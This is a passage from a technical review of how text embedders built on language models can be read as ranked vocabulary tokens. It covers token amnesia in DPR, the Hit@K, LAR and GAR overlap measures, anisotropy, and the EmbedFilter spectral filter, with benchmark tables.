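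Some of the lists were poor. For a passage about "Does He Love You", a duet recorded by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis, the top ten tokens were "he", "you", "him", "i", "it", "she", "his", "john", "we" and "love". The top 20 did not include either singer's name, "song" or "duet", apparently because the words of the title had displaced words about the passage's subject.

### Token amnesia and its repair

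Failed searches can coincide with names missing from the top of a passage vector's readout. For the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", DPR did not retrieve the passage about Michael Jack. The token "michael" ranked low in the readout of that passage's vector, even though it was in the passage's title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia.

To see whether the pattern was general, they compared DPR with BM25, an older search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. They kept only the questions for which BM25 put a correct passage in its top five, which ensured that the question and the passage shared important words. For each question, they recorded the rank of the shared token that came last in DPR's readout. This token typically ranked much higher when DPR had also found the passage than when it had missed it.

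Ram and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. An encoder that has rarely seen a name may both rank it low and place the passage badly, without one causing the other. They also tried to put the missing tokens back, in three steps.

1. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, search for a vector $s_t$ that makes BERT's output layer predict $t$ with a probability of about 90%, then rescale these vectors so that no direction dominates.
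2. For each question or passage, average the vectors $s_t$ of all its tokens, giving rare tokens more weight, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $\ell$.
3. Add a multiple of $\ell$ to the original embedding: $e' = e + \lambda \ell$.

This helped all three retrievers tested. The table gives nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) on BEIR, a collection of search datasets, and accuracy on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about particular people and things. Accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the first 20 results included a passage containing the answer.

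| Retriever | BEIR, original | BEIR, repaired | EntityQuestions, original | EntityQuestions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 21.4 | 26.4 | 49.7 | 65.4 |
| Spider | 27.4 | 29.5 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| S-MPNet | 43.1 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| BM25 | 42.9 | – | 71.4 | – |

The largest gains came on questions about names, as expected from token amnesia. On the EntityQuestions development set, the repair raised DPR's accuracy from 50.4% to 65.2%. Part of that gain came from the weighting of rare words, since accuracy rose only to 57.7% when every token had equal weight. On Natural Questions, where DPR had learned which words to keep, accuracy hardly changed (78.1% to 79.4%). On BEIR, more than half of S-MPNet's one-point average gain comes from one of the 18 datasets, ArguAna, where its score rose from 39.6 to 49.2.

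However, the repair adds every token of the text, including those the vector had never lost. For a retriever that compares vectors by dot product, such as DPR, the new score of question $q$ and passage $p$ is

$$e'_q \cdot e'_p = e_q \cdot e_p + \lambda\,(e_q \cdot \ell_p + \ell_q \cdot e_p) + \lambda^2\, \ell_q \cdot \ell_p$$

The last term compares the words of the two texts directly, much as BM25 does, and doesn't depend on the original embeddings. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding word matching to DPR. A narrower test would compare adding only the tokens that had dropped out of the list with adding an equal number that had not.

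### Eight embedders built on large language models

Ram and colleagues mention GPT-style embedders as a natural extension of their work. Nie and colleagues (ACL 2025) applied the readout to eight such embedders.

| Embedder | Backbone | Adaptation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGPT-nli | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Contrastive training on sentence pairs | Position-weighted mean |
| SGPT-msmarco | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Contrastive training on search data | Position-weighted mean |
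| OPT-EOL | OPT, 1.3 billion | One-word prompt | Last token |
| OPT-EOL+CSE | OPT, 1.3 billion | One-word prompt and contrastive training | Last token |
| LLaMA-EOL | LLaMA, 7 billion | One-word prompt | Last token |
| LLaMA-EOL+CSE | LLaMA, 7 billion | One-word prompt and contrastive training | Last token |
| GritLM | Mistral, 7 billion | Contrastive and next-token training together | Mean |
| LLM2Vec | Mistral, 7 billion | Fill-in-the-blank training, then contrastive training | Position-weighted mean |

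GritLM and LLM2Vec also switch to two-way attention, so each token's hidden state can reflect words on both sides of it. The selection covers most of the common ways to make an embedder but only four backbones.

Nie and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts from Wikipedia and followed the same procedure for each text and embedder.

1. Cut the text into tokens and remove repeats, leaving a set of distinct text tokens.
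2. Run the text through the embedder and pool the hidden states by the embedder's own rule.
3. Take the dot product of the embedding with every vector in the backbone's unembedding matrix.
4. Sort the vocabulary by this score and keep the top $K$ tokens.
5. Compare these with the text tokens from the first step.

They then did the same with the unmodified backbone, using the same pooling rule but no prompt.

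Their main example is a sentence that begins "Revealed in March 2003, it was released across Game Boy Advance" and later names other consoles and a November release. The backbones' lists included some related tokens, but most were words like "and" and "the". The embedders' lists contained more informative tokens, such as "game" and "November". They also contained "Nintendo", which isn't in the sentence. Nintendo made the Game Boy Advance, so the token is an association from the model's general knowledge, like DPR's "nine".

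Another of their Wikipedia sentences shows the change in stages. It says that the game company Ubisoft chose Chatwood because it wanted music with Persian elements. The top ten tokens for bare LLaMA included "The", "He", "She", "It", "In" and "This". With the one-word prompt, they included "Pers", the first piece of "Persian", but also "I", "we", "he" and "it". After contrastive training, they included "music", "musical", "Pers" and "Iran", but also "chat", which comes from the name Chatwood and would mislead anyone who had not seen the sentence.

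The bare model's list looks bad partly because last-token pooling makes it a ranking of possible next tokens. After a full stop, the next token is likely to begin a new sentence, so "The", "He" and "This" are reasonable candidates. The list is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks the topic. Nie and colleagues themselves believe that the backbone's embeddings already contain the key tokens, but that a single dominant direction favouring meaningless tokens hides them.

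### Three measures of overlap

Examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Nie and colleagues also defined three measures for the whole dataset. In these measures, $T_i$ is the set of distinct tokens in text $i$, $K_i$ is its size, $R_i^K$ is the set of top $K$ tokens in the readout, and $N$ is the number of texts.

Hit@K is the share of texts for which at least one of the top $K$ tokens occurs in the text:

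$$\text{Hit@K} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\, i : R_i^{K} \cap T_i \neq \emptyset \,\}\bigr|$$

The local alignment rate (LAR) takes as many readout tokens as the text has distinct tokens and averages the fraction that occur in the text:

$$\text{LAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|R_i^{K_i} \cap T_i|}{K_i}$$

The global alignment rate (GAR) pools the whole dataset. It is the number of different tokens that the readout recovers from at least one text, divided by the number of different tokens in all the texts:

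$$\text{GAR} = \frac{\bigl|\bigcup_i \,(R_i^{K_i} \cap T_i)\bigr|}{\bigl|\bigcup_i T_i\bigr|}$$

Hit@10 was high for all the backbones and embedders except LLaMA. Nie and colleagues don't explain why. Bare LLaMA tends to predict capitalised sentence openings, which may contribute, since "This" at the start of a sentence and "this" in the middle are different tokens. However, bare OPT makes similar predictions and scored high.

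LAR was low for all the embedders, meaning that most of the tokens in a text were missing from a list of the same length. GAR was higher for each embedder than for its backbone. Adding contrastive training to the one-word prompt lowered LAR and raised GAR in both OPT and LLaMA. Nie and colleagues repeated the measurements on 10,000 short sentences from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and on 10,000 longer documents from MS MARCO, a web search dataset. The values of LAR and GAR changed, but the pattern was the same.

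Training lowers LAR, but it could still make the lists more meaningful. Two possible readouts of the text "the cat sat on the mat", which has the distinct tokens {the, cat, sat, on, mat}, show how.

| Readout | Tokens found in the text | Hit | LAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cat, cats, kitten, mat, rug} | cat, mat | Yes | 2/5 |
| {the, on, a, and, of} | the, on | Yes | 2/5 |

A reader could guess the topic from the first list but not from the second, which would fit almost any English sentence. Neither Hit@K nor LAR distinguishes the two lists. Both measures also count "cats", "kitten" and "rug" as failures, although these tokens are good evidence that the vector carries the meaning of "cat" and "mat" and not just their spelling. Replacing "kitten" and "rug" with "sofa" and "tree" would not change the scores.

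The same thing happens with real embedders. For the sentence about Persian music, the top ten tokens of bare GPT-Neo include "in", "the", "to" and "as", which all occur in the sentence. SGPT-nli, the trained version, has "Persian" and "music", followed by "Music", "musical", "Persia", "Iranian" and several fragments. Only the first two are exact matches, so the bare model scores higher on a count of matches, four to two, even though its list doesn't indicate the topic.

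A low or falling LAR therefore has at least two explanations. The embedding may have shifted from the exact words of the text to variants and related words, or it may no longer reflect the text. The examples favour the first explanation, but LAR alone doesn't distinguish between them.

GAR is better than LAR at detecting lists that never change. If a second text, "the dog slept on the sofa", is added to the first, the two contain eight different tokens. One readout might recover "cat" and "mat" from the first text and "dog" and "sofa" from the second, while another recovers "the" and "on" both times. LAR is 2/5 for both readouts, but GAR is 4/8 for the first and 2/8 for the second. The difference grows with the number of texts. With 100 texts that each contributed three new content words, there would be 302 different tokens, and the two readouts would have GARs of 200/302 and 2/302. The higher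 GAR of the trained embedders is therefore good evidence that their lists vary with the text more than the backbones' lists do.

But a readout can recover varied tokens and still miss the important ones. One that recovered "sat" and "mat" from the first text and "slept" and "sofa" from the second would also score 4/8, without showing that either text was about an animal. GAR counts a token as fully recovered after one success, so if "cat" occurred in 50 texts, the readout would need to recover it from only one of them.

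A simple control, scoring each list against the tokens of another text as well, would make all three measures more informative. A list of function words would score almost as well on the other text, while a list specific to its own text would score much lower. The difference between the two scores would estimate how specific the list is to its text, though it would still give no credit for related words that the text doesn't contain, such as "kitten".

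### What makes a token key

Nie and colleagues call the top tokens the text's key tokens, but they measure only whether the tokens occur in the text. They judged the tokens to be key by looking at the lists. This judgement would be more convincing if they had decided which words were important before looking.

Their analysis of word classes partly addresses this. They took 500 pairs of search queries and documents from MS MARCO and recorded LLM2Vec's top five tokens for each text. They then traced the tokens back to the words in the text that contained them and labelled those words with a grammar tool. The words were mostly nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, but were less concentrated in particular grammatical roles or types of named entity. Nie and colleagues report similar results for the other embedders.

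This does show that the lists consist of more than function words, which Hit@10 can't show. How much more depends on how common nouns and adjectives were in the texts. About half the words in the Game Boy sentence are nouns or parts of names, so even a random choice of words would produce a fairly noun-heavy list. The analysis also covers only tokens that match a word in the text, so it leaves out associations like "Nintendo".

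Unless "key token" is defined beforehand, it is easy to find a reason why almost any token belongs in the list. In *Text2Token*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the tokens they read from several embedders for a sentence that begins "Noori is a 14-stringed instrument shaped like a guitar". One version of LLM2Vec gave "drum", "drums" and "instrument", which is a good result because the sentence later compares the sound to that of a djembe, a kind of drum. For another embedder, Llama2Vec, the list included "what". An and colleagues call this reasonable because the sentence explains what a Noori is, but by that standard "what" would be a key token of any sentence that explains what something is.

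The name "Noori" causes a different problem, because the Mistral tokenizer splits it into pieces, the first of which is "No". A reader who saw "No" near the top of a list would probably take it for a negation. In a version of LLM2Vec built on Llama 3, half of the top ten tokens were "Nor", "nor" or "Norris", which resemble the name only in spelling. An and colleagues count "Nor" as a variant of a word in the text, which fairly describes where the token came from but doesn't help a reader work out what the text was about.

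Even a good list can leave out the direction of a relationship, as an example about economics shows. The sentence explains that in 2000 the gross national product of the United States was lower than its gross domestic product (GDP), because the country paid more to the rest of the world than it received. LLM2Vec's top tokens were "G", "income", "payments", "world", "U", "less", "payment", "rece", "World" and "pay". Nearly all of these are pieces or variants of important words, but the list would fit equally well if GDP had been the lower figure and the payments had gone the other way. SGPT-nli's list included "poverty" and "impover", although the sentence is not about poverty, presumably because "less" and "income" often occur near such words.

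Ram and colleagues used a better criterion, counting a passage token as important if it occurred in a question that the passage answered. This criterion doesn't depend on the readout. But it is specific to search, and DPR had been trained on questions from the same collection, so a high score was partly a sign that the training had worked. That may be unavoidable, because which tokens are key can depend on the purpose of the embedding. Nie and colleagues found that the top tokens for the same sentence changed when they added an instruction or switched to an embedder trained on different data.

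An and colleagues scored words with a formula called TF-IDF, which gives a high score to words that are frequent in a text and rare elsewhere. They kept only nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, and used the scores to train embedders without contrastive learning. They froze the unembedding matrix and trained the rest of the model to produce an embedding whose readout favoured the high-scoring tokens. In a second stage, they took the targets from the backbone's own readout, adjusted to play down tokens that rank high for every text.

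The best of these embedders built on Llama 3 averaged 55.3 on 41 MTEB datasets, against 53.3 for a version of LLM2Vec that also trained without labelled data. It did much better on retrieval (41.6 against 22.4) and slightly worse on sentence similarity (72.9 against 75.6). An embedder that learns to point to key tokens can therefore be a good embedder, at least for search. Nie and colleagues observed the converse, that good embedders point to key tokens. The new result makes a real connection between pointing to key tokens and embedding well more likely, but it doesn't show that contrastive training works by selecting key tokens.

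It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens contributed. A method that trained the model to recover all the tokens of a text with equal weight averaged only 40.2. But when An and colleagues used their own targets with two-way attention, changing only the pooling rule from last token to mean lowered the average from 54.0 to 39.8. A difference in pooling can therefore matter as much as the difference between the two methods.

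### Which models show the effect

Nie and colleagues call the phenomenon universal in their abstract, and they knew of no exception among embedders built on large language models. In preliminary experiments, however, many embedders with fewer than a billion parameters did not show it, including SimCSE, GTE, Contriever and E5. They then limited the study to large language models. They give no figures for the smaller embedders, so it is unclear whether their token lists were meaningless or only somewhat worse.

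The exceptions are hard to reconcile with DPR, which gives readable lists despite having only 110 million parameters. Nie and colleagues treat Ram and colleagues' three retrievers as special cases, though the published token statistics cover only DPR. Small size evidently does not prevent the effect, so the difference between DPR and E5 must come from something other than size, or from size combined with something else.

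Nie and colleagues offer two conjectures about the smaller models. Fine-tuning may change a small model's embedding space more because the model has so few parameters. In BERT-style models, the extra network $g$ between the hidden state and the token vectors may also leave the embedding too far from those vectors for a direct connection.

Ram and colleagues' results bear on the second conjecture. They passed the vectors through the whole output layer, including $g$, and DPR's lists were readable, so a more complicated output layer is not a barrier in itself if one uses all of it. Multiplying by the token vectors alone leaves out $g$, which could easily produce nonsense. Nie and colleagues don't specify which method they used for the smaller models. Ram and colleagues point out that because of $g$, even a token's own vector need not give that token the highest score when fed into BERT's output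 layer.

The comparison also mixes size with design, because the small models named as exceptions are BERT-style embedders and the large ones all have GPT-style backbones. Testing smaller GPT-style embedders would help to separate the two. SGPT and OPT both come in versions with 125 million parameters, and OPT needs only the one-word prompt. If their lists were as good as those of the larger versions, the design of the output layer would be the more likely explanation, whereas unreadable lists would point to size.

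A simpler explanation for why the effect survives in large models may be that their developers often change them very little. OPT-EOL+CSE, LLaMA-EOL+CSE and LLM2Vec all used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. GritLM's contrastive training was combined with next-token prediction, which directly rewarded keeping its hidden states compatible with the output layer. OPT-EOL and LLaMA-EOL had no further training. Most of the eight embedders were therefore likely to stay readable for reasons that have little to do with key tokens. A harder test would be an embedder whose developers updated all its weights on hundreds of millions of text pairs without also training it on next-token prediction.

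Later work has extended the observations but not fully replicated them. An and colleagues also examined Llama2Vec and versions of LLM2Vec built on Llama 3, and again found mostly relevant tokens. But Nie, Zhang and Wu worked on both studies, and the later study's comparison of existing embedders relies on individual examples. Llama2Vec is also a weak test, because it was trained partly to recover a text's tokens from its embedding.

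Wu and colleagues, a separate group, took readouts from unmodified models, and these agree with Nie and colleagues' backbone lists. But the readouts don't show whether contrastive training brings out the key tokens.

Nie and colleagues studied only English embedders because, they explained, too few multilingual ones based on large language models were available at the time. A multilingual study would also need to change the measures. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) illustrates why, using related vectors that represent emotions instead of texts. The vectors came from English stories, but when the researchers multiplied them by the unembedding matrix of Gemma, which has a multilingual vocabulary, the top tokens included words from other languages, word fragments and emoji. For "loving", they included "goofy", "tenderness" and a rare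 Chinese character.

Some of these tokens had no evident connection to the emotion, while others were reasonable matches in another language or script. Hit@K, LAR and GAR would count both as misses. For example, if the tokens read from a multilingual embedding of "the cat sat on the mat" included the Spanish "gato" and the French "chat", neither would count as a hit, even though both mean "cat".

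## Interventions that remove what favours common words

Changing the vectors might settle whether a single dominant direction hides the key tokens in a backbone's embeddings, which reading more token lists can't do. Nie and colleagues moved the embeddings along that direction and read the tokens again. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues went further with EmbedFilter, which removes half or more of the directions in the embedding space, and measured whether the embeddings became more useful. Both interventions rely on an older observation that the vectors inside language models crowd together.

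### Embeddings in a narrow cone

If vectors were spread evenly over all directions, two chosen at random would have a cosine of 0 on average. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this average for words in three models and found it well above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and usually describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

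Vectors form a cone if they all contain the same large component. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and their mean is $\mu$. The average cosine between the embeddings of two random texts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[e_a \cdot e_b] = \mu \cdot \mu = \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) estimated the mean embedding of various trained models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The mean's length was 0.85 for e5-large-instruct, so two unrelated sentences have a cosine of about 0.72 on average in that model. For MiniLM-L6 the length was 0.19, so the average cosine is about 0.04.

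The vectors of individual tokens show a similar pattern. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that these vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, which lies away from the origin. The cone therefore mostly results from a shift that the vectors all share.

The shared part of the vectors is strongly related to word frequency. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) improved older word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context, by subtracting the mean and removing a few dominant directions. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes the removed components as encoding frequency instead of meaning.

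### A single direction that favours common tokens

Nie and colleagues ran a collection of texts through each backbone and applied singular value decomposition to the embeddings. This gives perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$, ordered from largest to smallest by the sum of the embeddings' squared coordinates along each one. They don't mention subtracting the mean first. If they didn't, and the embeddings share a large component, $u_1$ lies close to the direction of the mean.

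For each text $i$, they compared the backbone's embedding $h_i$ with the embedder's $\hat h_i$ and averaged the change along each direction:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat h_i - h_i)\cdot u_j$$

The shift along the first direction, $v_1$, was far larger than the others. In six of the eight embedders, it was a large decrease.

They then split each embedding into its part along $u_1$ and the rest. Token scores are linear, so the score of token $t$ splits in the same way:

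$$w_t \cdot h = (u_1 \cdot h)(w_t \cdot u_1) + w_t \cdot h^{\text{rest}}$$

Their example was a sentence about a 2018 crime film called "Making a Killing". The first part contributed much more to the scores of meaningless tokens than to those of meaningful ones. This suggested a simple intervention, which was to leave everything else alone and change only the coordinate along $u_1$:

$$h^{\text{adj}} = h + \lambda u_1$$

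They set $\lambda$ to 0.95, 1 and 1.05 times $v_1$. Adjusting GPT-Neo's embedding of the film sentence by the shift measured in SGPT-nli brought more of the sentence's content words into the top ten. They report the same result, with varying strength, for three other pairs of backbone and embedder.

In the three-dimensional example from the start, the first entry of $h$ plays the role of $u_1$. Setting $\lambda = -2.5$ changes the horse text's embedding from $(3, 1.4, 0.1)$ to $(0.5, 1.4, 0.1)$.

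| Token | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| horse | 4.3 | −1.25 | 3.05 |
| riding | 3.6 | −1.25 | 2.35 |
| bank | 1.7 | −1.25 | 0.45 |

"Horse" now wins, although nothing about horses has been added.

The published evidence for the adjustment is thin because all four pairs use the same sentence. Nie and colleagues had already computed their overlap measures for 10,000 texts, and repeating this for the adjusted embeddings would have been the obvious next step. The amount of adjustment comes from the trained embedder, and they varied it by only 5% either way, so it is unclear whether someone with only the backbone could find a setting that works for most texts.

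### Two exceptions

GritLM's coordinate along $u_1$ rose slightly instead of falling, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the model's additional training on next-token prediction. Its token lists are still readable. For the sentence about gross national product, its top ten tokens were "payments", "G", "income", "world", "rece", "U", "rest", "US", "the" and "Pay". If the common component did grow, content tokens can rank highest without the decrease that is supposed to reveal them.

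The increase may also be an artefact of sign. A singular vector multiplied by −1 is equally valid, so whether a change along $u_1$ counts as an increase depends on which version the software returns. If the backbone's embeddings started on the negative side, a small increase would bring them closer to zero and weaken the common component. This would also explain why adjusting the embedding from Mistral, GritLM's backbone, by GritLM's own shift reportedly brought out key tokens, which strengthening the common component should not do. Publishing the starting coordinates would show whether this is what happened.

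The other exception is LLaMA with the one-word prompt, which didn't show the large decrease. Nie and colleagues suggest that it is a weak embedder. They cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that powerful models converge on similar representations while weaker ones differ. However, OPT with the one-word prompt also had no contrastive training, and its first component fell as the others' did.

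### What a fixed shift can reveal

After the adjustment, the score of token $t$ is

$$w_t \cdot h^{\text{adj}} = w_t \cdot h + \lambda\,(w_t \cdot u_1)$$

The last term gives each token a bonus or penalty that is the same for every text in the collection. In the toy example, "the" always loses 5 points. If "horse" scored two points higher for one text than for another before the adjustment, it still does afterwards. The adjustment can therefore reveal a text's content tokens, but any differences between the texts' token lists must come from the original embeddings. This is good evidence that the backbone's embeddings already contain the information. It also means that the adjusted vectors lack whatever contrastive training teaches a model about particular texts.

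Adding the same vector to every embedding also leaves the distances between texts unchanged, because the added vector cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another. In the toy example, the horse text and the banking text are 1.84 apart before and after, but their cosine falls from 0.85 to 0.24. The adjustment can therefore help a search engine that ranks by cosine, but it makes no difference to one that ranks by distance unless that engine rescales the adjusted vectors to length 1 before comparing them.

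Ren and colleagues tested several corrections on five real embedders, although these had already had contrastive training. They used between 333 and 462 tasks from MMTEB. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Embedder | Length of mean | Subtract the mean | Subtract the mean, rescale to length 1 | Remove the mean's direction, rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.62 |
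| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.69 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.23 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

Subtracting the same vector from every embedding barely changed the scores, as expected, because it leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged. It doesn't help trained classifiers either, because they can absorb a fixed shift in their constant term. Scores rose only when the researchers also rescaled the vectors, which makes distances depend on angles.

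In a larger test of 38 embedders, removing the mean's direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. Models with longer means tended to benefit more (a correlation of 0.72). Ren and colleagues acknowledge adding models with long means after noticing this pattern, so the share of embedders that benefit is probably lower in general. The gains were also small, so a large shared vector can evidently remain after contrastive training without doing much harm.

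It is harder to tell which direction is responsible. Mu and Viswanath's method subtracts the mean and then removes the direction along which the centred embeddings vary most. That direction had a cosine of only 0.03 to 0.51 with the mean, yet the method's results were within 0.18 points of those from removing the mean's direction. Removing a random direction had no effect. Ren and colleagues conclude that the mean may be one useful direction among several. But Mu and Viswanath's method also subtracts the mean, so the two methods have more in common than the cosines suggest.

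### What the average shift leaves out

The finding that the first component dominates depends on how Nie and colleagues measured change. Their $v_j$ is a signed average, so movements in opposite directions cancel. Suppose training raises the animal entry by 1 for every text about animals and lowers it by 1 for as many other texts. The two groups are now 2 further apart, but the average shift is 0. Contrastive training is designed to produce such changes, because it pushes texts apart.

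Rearranging the formula makes the limitation clearer. If $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the mean embeddings of the backbone and the embedder, then

$$v_j = (\hat\mu - \mu)\cdot u_j$$

So the analysis describes only how the centre of the embeddings moved, not how the texts moved relative to each other. Averaging the squares of the individual changes would have captured both. The first component might still rank first on that measure, but its lead could be much smaller.

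A change in vector length could also mislead. If an embedder's vectors were half as long as the backbone's, token rankings and cosines would stay the same, but the coordinate along $v_1$ would drop sharply because the backbone's mean has its largest coordinate there. The rescaling step after the last layer limits such changes in length for embedders that use the last token. Mean pooling allows larger changes, since the average of hidden states is shorter when they point in different directions.

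Nie and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting only the first component does not match the quality of existing embedders, though they give no benchmark scores for the adjusted vectors. If training mostly lowered one shared component, the adjustment should have recovered most of the benefit of training. The gap suggests that much of training's effect comes from text-specific changes that are averaged out in $v_j$.

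### Where the pull towards common words comes from

Nie and colleagues also could not explain why ordinary training produces this kind of space. Research on the vectors of individual tokens offers one possible answer. When a language model predicts a token, the gradient for token $t$'s output vector is

$$(p_t - y_t)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability and $y_t$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the rest. Both sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the centre of the token vectors where it was.

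Developers usually train language models with a different method, Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the size of past gradients (the average squared gradient, or "second moment"). According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), the estimate for a token's vector is proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore makes updates to rare tokens larger relative to those for common tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the whole set of vectors drifts. The paper proposes using one estimate, averaged over the vocabulary, for all tokens.

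This could produce a direction that favours common words. At any training step, nearly every token is the wrong answer, and its vector moves away from the hidden state. If the boosted updates of rare tokens dominate this drift, their vectors end up pointing away from the typical hidden state, so a hidden state far along the typical direction gives them all low scores. However, the research on Adam examined token vectors, not text embeddings.

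A second possible source is the last layer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined how GPT-2 completes prompts about the capitals of countries. The probability of the right answer rose through the later layers and then dropped near the end. In the last layer, attention copied information about frequent tokens such as "and" and "a" from the first position to the final one. The layer's other main component, a small network applied at each position, pushed the hidden state away from the right answer and towards an "average token". This is the mean of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs:

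$$\bar w = \sum_t f_t\, w_t$$

In the toy vocabulary, with frequencies of 90% for "the", 4% for "horse" and 3% each for "riding" and "bank", the average token is $(1.85, 0.125, 0.06)$. Its only large entry is the first, which represents commonness.

Moving towards the average token makes sense for prediction, because the loss is very high when a model gives the actual next token a tiny probability. Suppressing both effects in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the right answer in one example from 5.5% to 25.9%. The result also suggests that much of the pull towards common words may enter in the last layer, which would be a more specific reason why embeddings from slightly earlier layers do better on similarity tests. A useful next test would be whether suppressing the two effects also improves last-layer embeddings.

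### EmbedFilter and the unembedding matrix

Wu and colleagues used a reconstructed average token to find which directions make an embedding favour frequent tokens. They looked for these directions in the model's weights, so they didn't need a sample of texts.

They applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row for each token. This gives perpendicular directions $q_1, \dots, q_d$ in the embedding space, each with a singular value:

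$$\sigma_j = \lVert W q_j \rVert$$

Moving an embedding one unit along $q_j$ changes all the token scores, and $\sigma_j$ is the overall size of that change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Directions nearer the top of the spectrum have a larger $\sigma_j$, so they affect token scores more.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the unembedding matrix of LLaMA 2 has one singular value much larger than the rest, and that tokens' coordinates along the matching direction closely track their frequency. This gave a reason to expect the directions with the largest singular values to reflect word frequency. Wu and colleagues found that directions at both ends of the spectrum are associated with frequent tokens, and in the Qwen model the association is stronger at the bottom. That is surprising because the directions with the smallest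 singular values have little effect on the scores as a whole, but their effect could be concentrated on a few common tokens.

EmbedFilter keeps the middle of the spectrum and discards both ends. If $l$ and $r$ mark the limits of the part to keep, the new embedding is

$$e' = \sum_{j=l}^{r} (q_j \cdot e)\, q_j$$

The filter keeps half, a quarter or an eighth of the directions. A search index can then store only the coordinates $q_j \cdot e$. For Qwen, this is 448, 224 or 112 numbers per text instead of 896. Distances and cosines between the filtered embeddings stay the same in this shorter form, because the $q_j$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The paper's proof of this wrongly treats the filter as the identity, which would mean that filtering changed nothing, but the conclusion is correct.

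The filter also changes the readout. Before filtering, Mistral's top six tokens for one example text were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". After filtering, they were "hidden" (twice), "activation", "Hidden", "lens" and "activ". Llama's filtered list was less clear, with "activations" and "representations" alongside "ambre" and "sole".

### Effects on benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 49 MTEB datasets with two prompts, PromptEOL and Echo. PromptEOL is the one-word prompt. Echo gives the model the text twice, so that tokens in the second copy can use information from the whole first copy. The table shows average scores.

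| Model and prompt | No filter | Half kept | Quarter kept | Eighth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptEOL | 50.07 | 54.57 | 53.47 | 51.43 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Echo | 46.03 | 52.55 | 51.50 | 49.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PromptEOL | 55.13 | 56.79 | 56.78 | 56.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Echo | 53.52 | 57.70 | 57.32 | 56.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, PromptEOL | 49.47 | 51.50 | 52.26 | 52.35 |
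| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Echo | 53.21 | 56.10 | 56.25 | 55.82 |

Every filtered version beat its baseline, even when the filter removed seven eighths of the directions. A single PromptEOL run with the filter also matched or beat MetaEOL, which runs the model eight times per text, averaging 54.57 against 52.23 on Qwen and 56.79 against 56.73 on Llama. Adding the filter to MetaEOL raised its averages to 55.39 on Qwen and 58.79 on Llama, so the two methods are partly complementary.

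The gains were uneven across tasks. For Qwen with PromptEOL, keeping half the directions raised sentence similarity from 63.0 to 69.5 and retrieval from 27.3 to 34.7, but classification only from 69.2 to 70.3. Keeping an eighth lowered classification to 66.1, while similarity was still 68.0, well above the baseline. Similarly, keeping an eighth for Llama with Echo raised retrieval from 30.1 to 37.8 but lowered classification from 68.8 to 67.5.

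Cosine similarity can't ignore an unhelpful direction, as a trained classifier can learn to do. The filter therefore seems to help mainly by removing directions that distort cosine similarity, though this also removes some information that a classifier could have used. Unlike adding $\lambda u_1$, which can be undone exactly, filtering discards each text's own coordinates along the removed directions, and they can't be recovered from the filtered vector.

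### Which end of the spectrum matters

To find out what produced the gains, Wu and colleagues removed other halves of Qwen's directions, again with PromptEOL.

| What they removed | MTEB average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| The first half of the vector's entries | 49.13 |
| A random half of the entries | 49.27 |
| The half with the largest singular values | 47.53 |
| The half with the smallest singular values | 53.19 |
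| The middle of the spectrum | 47.13 |
| Both ends (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| The directions that most favour frequent tokens | 54.19 |

Removing arbitrary entries slightly lowered the score, so shortening the vectors does not in itself improve it. Removing only the top half of the spectrum lowered it more, although that is where one would first look for word frequency. A single dominant direction could still favour common words, because the top half of Qwen's spectrum contains 448 directions and most of them presumably carry content. Removing only the first few would test that idea more directly.

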